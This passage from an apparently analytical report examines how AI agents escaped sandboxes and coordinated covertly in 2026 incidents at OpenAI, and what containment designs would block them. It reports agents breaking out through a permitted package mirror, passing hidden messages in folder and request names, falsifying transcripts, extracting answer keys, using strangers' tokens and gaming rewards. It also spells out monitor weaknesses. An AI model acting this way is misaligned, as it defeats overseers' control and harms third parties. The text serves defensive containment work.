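Metere does not report how often the monitor flags ordinary messages. A monitor that flagged everything would also have caught all 20 trials, and Metere acknowledges that one stage can mistake a harmless attachment or a random identifier for hidden data. Catching 20 out of 20 is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 86 percent. Metere works at Enclawed, whose product includes the monitor, and built both the defence and the hiding methods used to test it. An outside test on a company's real messages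 would be much more informative.

### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms matter so much because hidden work is probably rare. Suppose agents make a million tool calls, of which 100 are bad. A detector catches 90 percent of the bad calls and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the good ones. It raises 90 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 100}{0.9 \times 100 + 0.001 \times 999{,}900} \approx \frac{90}{1{,}090} \approx 8\%.$$

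Staff who spent half an hour on each alarm would need 545 hours to find the 90 bad calls. The 1 percent false-alarm rate used in the timing tests would produce about 10,000 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 11,000 good calls.

Grouping calls by session can help a great deal. Suppose the million calls come from 10,000 sessions of 100 calls each, and the bad calls all come from five sessions, with 20 in each. The owner investigates a session only if the detector flags at least three of its calls. A good session averages 0.1 false alarms, so only about one in 6,600 good sessions is investigated, while a bad session almost always is.

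| | Each call separately | Grouped by session |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 90 | 5 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | 1 or 2 |
| Share that are real | 8% | About 77% |

Both columns use the same detector. The results are better in the second column because bad calls in this example come in clusters, while false alarms occur at random. In practice, one unusual but legitimate task may set off a cluster of false alarms, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

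Grouping requests by identity works the same way, but each agent needs its own credential, and the agents at OpenAI shared one. An owner can also group requests by the part of a service they affect. For example, the roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board sent an average of about 60 messages and files each over several days, which adds up to more than 70,000 items stored in one cache.

### What an alarm leaves open

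A detector can show that an agent uploaded a file, but whether the upload was hidden work depends on what the owner had agreed to. If the owner never decided whether agents may save notes in the package service, better statistics won't show whether uploading them there was hidden work.

A lack of alarms is also weak evidence that nothing is happening. Researchers can measure a detection rate only on cases they know about, usually because they planted them. OpenAI calls the April 20 file the "first known instance" of its kind, so earlier ones may have gone unnoticed. Metere points out that researchers have designed ways to hide messages in text so that statistical methods provably can't detect them. Even a perfect content filter would let an agent convey one bit of information by choosing whether to send a message at all.

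Investigators also need records that the agent can't change. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Records from a separate system offer a useful check. For example, the timestamps from Alibaba's firewall could be compared with the training logs. But a firewall records only traffic, so its records couldn't show whether the mining was ROME's own idea.

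## How should a sandbox treat the tools it permits?

An owner who limits what a service can do for an agent has less to detect. On July 9, 2026, an agent at OpenAI gained administrator control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. According to OpenAI, the agent then exploited a flaw in Artifactory, which the controls allowed it to use, and reached the internet from there.

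The barrier around the sandbox worked, but a permitted service had a connection that the agent lacked. A sandbox's boundary therefore includes everything its permitted services can store, reveal, compute or reach. If a sandbox has no internet access but can use a mirror that does, the owner should treat the sandbox as having internet access until they have shown otherwise.

| Permitted service | Can store | Can reveal | Can compute | Can reach |
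|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Files, folder names, requested names | What other sandboxes have fetched | Very little | Package collections, or the whole internet |
| Checker | Submissions | Hidden answers | Whatever a submission makes it run | Whatever the test machine can contact |
| Page-rendering service | Saved pages | The contents of pages | Scripts in a page | Any site it agrees to open |

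Most of these abilities come from software that works as designed, so fixing flaws won't remove them.

### Why the fixes of early July failed

OpenAI made its first fixes to Artifactory after the July 4 outage to stop agents from taking over the service. The fixes worked for a while. Agents tried to regain administrator rights on July 9 but did not succeed until July 13, when they used a different flaw.

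The fixes did much less to keep agents off the internet. Agents reached an outside website about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and only about three hours after the start of the earliest July runs that Wijk and colleagues studied.

The rebuilt service still had an internet connection, served many sandboxes at once, and stored data that one agent could leave and another could find. Agents no longer needed the shared credential, and the restrictions on requests left several ways to write a message. Wijk and colleagues found messages in folder names, the names of requested pages, and labels attached to stored items, so an owner who blocks only one of these leaves the others open.

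A simple test could have exposed the problem. The owner starts two sandboxes and has an agent in one try to leave a mark while an agent in the other looks for it. OpenAI doesn't mention running such a test before its evaluations resumed on July 7. Three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), have since published voluntary advice on such incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). One of its ten practices is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume.

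### What OpenAI changed after the breach

On July 20, OpenAI required every agent in the affected research environment to run in a small virtual machine and at first denied all of them outbound network access. It blocked their access to Artifactory and later removed the service from the environment. It then began building a more permanent design. The table shows the main repairs from both July responses and the later design.

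| Repair | Weakness it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the shared credential | The owner couldn't tell agents apart, and the credential allowed writing | Requests that need no credential |
| Restricting request types | Agents could do more than installing packages requires | Allowed requests that leave a mark |
| Running agents' code in virtual machines | Code could escape to the machine underneath | Contact through a service that two machines share |
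| Two independent network layers | One flaw or wrong setting could open a way out | A route that both layers allow |
| Isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services | A permitted service could lead around the other barriers | The same problem, if a replacement has the same connections |

Virtual machines isolate agents more strongly than containers do, because a container shares the core of its host's operating system. On July 19, agents used a publicly known flaw in that core to get from a container running Artifactory to the machine underneath. A virtual machine has its own core, so a similar flaw is less likely to give an agent control of the host. But the July 9 agent didn't need to break out of its virtual machine, because it could get out through Artifactory.

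The two network layers work separately, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of machines. Suppose an agent has chances *a* and *b* of getting past them, and a chance *m* of getting out through a service that both layers allow. If the three are independent, its chance of escape is

$$m + (1-m)\,ab.$$

If the two network layers and the service each fail 5 percent of the time, the agent would get past both layers only 0.25 percent of the time. Including the service raises its chance of getting out to about 5.2 percent, so adding a third network layer would hardly help unless the owner also fixed the service.

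OpenAI's new design takes this into account by barring high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system, except for a cached web service that some of them need. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to test the barriers regularly. This is sensible because a later change to one system can reopen a route that an earlier repair closed. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the repairs, so OpenAI's own account is still the only evidence that they work. Some of the work is also unfinished.

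### A package mirror for many agents

Suppose a company runs 200 coding agents in separate sandboxes, and each agent needs about 50 packages from the same mirror. The owner wants the agents to be able to install packages but do nothing else with the mirror.

The owner starts by giving each sandbox its own credential, which expires at the end of the run, and refusing any request without one. The owner can then trace a request, set a limit for each agent, and cut off one agent without stopping the others, though credentials alone don't prevent hidden work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, also recommends a separate identity for every agent and short-lived credentials. The owner needs a system for issuing and cancelling these credentials, and it has to be automatic if a company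 runs thousands of agents.

Each credential should allow downloads only. This limits storage and message passing, because an agent can no longer upload its notes. The owner shouldn't rely on the credential's name, since OpenAI's "reader" credential could also write. Instead, the owner should try to upload a file, create a folder and add a label, and check that all three fail. This restriction hinders agents whose job includes building packages, so the owner can give each of them a private upload area and delete it after the run.

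Even a download can change an ordinary mirror, because the mirror keeps a copy of any package it didn't already have. To prevent this, the owner can load a fixed list of packages before any agent starts and disconnect the mirror from the internet. Agents then can't reach the internet through the mirror. A download also no longer shows other agents that somebody wanted the package, because the copy was already there. All 200 sandboxes can share one cache without this leak, as long as the mirror refuses unlisted names and doesn't store those names where agents can see them.

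A fixed list would have blocked most of what agents stored in OpenAI's busiest cache. The cache held about 18.8 million entries apart from the message board, and fewer than 5 percent of them looked like ordinary use to Wijk and colleagues on an initial inspection. That figure probably understates ordinary use, because a package that a thousand agents install may be only one entry.

The fixed list is also the step most likely to block legitimate work. If a run needs 50 packages and each independently has a 99 percent chance of being on the list, the chance that all 50 are there is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61 percent, so nearly four runs in ten would lack at least one. With a 99.9 percent chance for each package, about one run in twenty would. The real share of runs affected is probably lower because missing packages tend to cluster in unusual tasks, but the owner still needs a quick way to review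 requests for additions.

The mirror should also hide what other users are doing, including their downloads and anything they have stored. This limits agents passing messages to each other, and they may never learn that others are using the service. It also stops a later run from using what an earlier run left behind. On July 19, agents from a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache that needed no login, and used it to regain administrator rights. The owner should also wipe leftover files between runs. Agents won't be able to browse the mirror to see what is available, but the owner can give them the package list as a file.

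A quota limits overuse and how much information can pass through any channel the owner has missed. A limit of 200 downloads would allow each of the 50 packages one attempt and three retries. But if three layers of software turn one tool call into 27 requests, as in the earlier example, a brief outage would use up the quota during the eighth package. This is another reason to allow retries at only one layer.

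Even a strict quota might not stop a message board. Participants in OpenAI's main board sent an average of about 60 messages and files each. The board's 1.2 million entries average about 1,000 per participant, so a limit of 200 requests would have made large files much harder to send, but most short messages would have fitted within it.

Finally, the mirror should send its logs to a separate machine that agents can't write to or read. This gives the owner a record to trust, though it doesn't directly limit hidden work. In July, some agents realized they could edit logs inside their own sandboxes, and correctly concluded that these weren't the records that counted. If agents could read a log that shows the name in every request, one agent could use those names to leave text for another. Keeping the logs requires storage, and reviewing them requires staff time.

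One agent could still signal another by slowing the mirror down and letting the other measure the delay. Preventing this would require separate mirrors or fixed response times, which many owners would reasonably decide isn't worth doing.

### A checker for many attempts

A checker has to reveal something to be useful, so its owner can only limit how much it reveals. A submission limit should apply to the whole task, not to each agent. Suppose 300 copies of an agent work on the same task and each may submit five answers. If they share the results, 1,500 replies of "pass" or "fail" can reveal up to 1,500 bits, more than the 812 bits in the answer key that Whitehill extracted. A limit of 20 submissions for the task allows at most 20 bits, but most copies could not submit. Giving each copy different hidden tests lets them all submit, but the owner has to write more tests.

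Agents may share results even when it hurts their own scores. Wijk and colleagues describe agents on the July message board that recruited others to run risky experiments, choosing those with little budget left. Some recruits broke their own runs while giving the group useful information. An owner therefore can't assume that each agent will save its submissions for itself.

Coarser replies, such as the Ladder's, also limit what agents learn about the hidden tests. But they help honest agents less, so error messages that reveal nothing about those tests should stay detailed.

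To limit how much a submission can compute and what it can reach, the checker can run each one in a new virtual machine with a time limit and no network connection, then delete the machine. In July, some agents set up programs that would start when the agents submitted their answers and send information about the scorer back to the message board. Such a program can't send anything without a network connection, but the checker also can't test software that needs a connection.

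Limits on the checker don't protect answers that agents can work out without it. ExploitGym's flags came from a formula, and OpenAI had used the formula's default secret value. Agents figured this out within hours, partly from the published paper. Choosing a private value would have easily prevented it.

### A service that opens web pages

A fixed list of destinations limits which sites a fetching or rendering service can contact. The list has to leave out sites that will fetch other pages on request, because even one can give agents access to all the sites that aren't on the list. When agents first got Artifactory to contact an outside address of their choice, on June 4, they picked a public relay of this kind. The drawback of a fixed list is that agents can't follow a useful link to a site the owner didn't think of.

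The service should also refuse to upload data or pass on login details. In May, agents with web access through OpenAI's controlled cache used strangers' tokens to set up programs on Hugging Face. A service that could only read public pages would have prevented this, though it would also have kept agents from reading pages that require a login.

Turning off scripts limits the computation a page can do and stops it from gathering data from several other sites, as happened with the screenshot service. If a page needs scripts, the owner can allow them but block contact with any site that isn't on the list.

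If scripts run at all, the owner should limit processor time as well as requests, because a single page can start a very long calculation. With a limit of two seconds per page and 100 pages per run, an agent can get at most 200 seconds of processing, though a few unusually demanding pages won't finish loading. A low limit per page also makes borrowing less worthwhile, according to the break-even condition from the checksum experiment.

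The owner of a public screenshot service can apply these limits but can't know which callers are in sandboxes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends tailoring security guidance to the parts of a system each party controls. In this case, the sandbox owner has to block public rendering services or provide a restricted one.

### What current guidance covers

Official guidance covers identities, permissions and *egress* (traffic that leaves a sandbox) better than it covers shared services. The international guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate recommends an approved list of tools, the fewest possible permissions, and human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, including network egress. It also recommends denying agents write access to logs.

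The same guidance warns about poor separation between agents' environments and about compromised agents that operate through "hidden channels", but it doesn't discuss services that several sandboxes share. It only partly covers metering. It recommends rate limits and ways to interrupt long-running tasks, but an owner could follow that advice and still let one short request start an hour of work on somebody else's server.

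The advice from NIST, NSA and CISA has a useful definition of an incident, which includes significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise "explicit or implicit policies" about the scope of its task. This could cover a message board even if the owner had never written a rule against one. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the advice the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for sandboxes in AI model tests. None of the advice's ten headings mentions shared services or metering, although both would fit under the first, on technical controls.

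NIST is preparing sets of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), part of a NIST series, is about agent identity. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026).

Some of the guidance concentrates on attackers. A draft that NIST (2026) released for comment in November classifies attacks on agent systems and ways to reduce them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* names prompt injection through outside content as the primary threat for coding agents. Barriers against attackers also restrain an agent that nobody has attacked, but an owner who thinks only about attackers has less reason to check whether two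 ordinary agents can see each other's downloads. OpenAI's repair plan is more specific on this point than the official guidance because it treats shared services as possible routes out of a sandbox.

### Removing the reason to look for a way round

Barriers don't change what an agent is trying to do, and many of the agents on OpenAI's message board had tasks that no model had ever solved. In another example OpenAI gives from training, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but its interface had no way to set the time. After a long search, the agent found that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time. It received a reward, so training reinforced the break-in.

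The owner could have caught this by having a person or a script complete the task first, using only the tools and permissions the agent would have. Doing this for every task is harder. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure, subtle configuration errors and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every problem has an intended solution. For the hardest tasks, there may be no known solution to check. Removing every unsolved task would also remove the ones that could be used to measure whether a future model has improved.

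Agents also need an approved way to report that they are stuck. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a human by default. For example, the agent that needed a protein database in May could have been given a "missing file" button to message the people running the task, instead of having only Artifactory to request it through.

A button won't help much if training gives a report the same score as a failure. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, a failure 0, and a report *r*. On a broken task, an agent that keeps going earns *q* points on average, where *q* is its chance of passing by cheating. On a hard but solvable task, it earns *s* by honest work. To encourage reports on broken tasks without making agents give up on hard ones, the owner needs

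$$q < r < s.$$

If cheating works 20 percent of the time and honest work solves a hard task 10 percent of the time, no value of *r* satisfies this. If better barriers reduce successful cheating to 1 percent, a report could earn 0.05 points. This simple model ignores cheating on solvable tasks, but it shows why a reporting channel works better alongside strong barriers. The owner could also reward only reports that a reviewer confirms, which would allow a higher score per report but take staff time.

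OpenAI plans to train its models to be more honest about uncertainty and failure, but the plan doesn't mention a channel for reporting broken tasks. Neither OpenAI's report nor the outside investigation tests whether such a channel would have kept agents off the message board.

Preliminary tests suggest that an agent's instructions and surrounding software affect its behavior. On ExploitGym, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions used in its public products. The tests changed both together, so they don't show the effect of the instructions alone. Even a drop that large isn't enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents and a single one can start a message board.

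### Do tight limits make agents less useful?

Many engineers would object that these limits make an agent much less useful. A coding agent that can't install an unexpected package or read an unfamiliar website will fail at jobs a human programmer could finish. OpenAI had this in mind when it set up its original environment, where some tasks needed browsing or packages.

Tight limits can cause the behaviour they are meant to prevent, as they did in May when two agents couldn't get the files they needed. If a fixed package list leaves nearly four runs in ten without something they need, it will put many more agents in the same position. A limit therefore needs a quick way to request an exception, and the owner should count blocked tasks as well as blocked attacks.

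But a restriction that blocks more legitimate work doesn't necessarily stop more attacks. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, a prompt-based defence reduced the share of legitimate tasks an agent completed from 90.4 to 64.6 percent, and 57.1 percent of attacks still succeeded. Another defence, AgentDoG, left the agent able to complete 85.9 percent of tasks but stopped hardly any attacks. ResGate let the agent complete more tasks than either defence and stopped more attacks. These tests concerned requests from strangers, not shared services, but a specific limit may have the same advantage in a sandbox. For example, making a mirror read-only doesn't hinder an agent that only installs packages.

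The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. This seems right for an evaluation of hacking skills, where a leak can harm outsiders and contact between agents spoils the result, but it is too strict as a rule for all agents. A company whose coding agents all work on one product may lose little if they learn from each other, and could give them a shared folder for notes instead of trying to close every channel between them.
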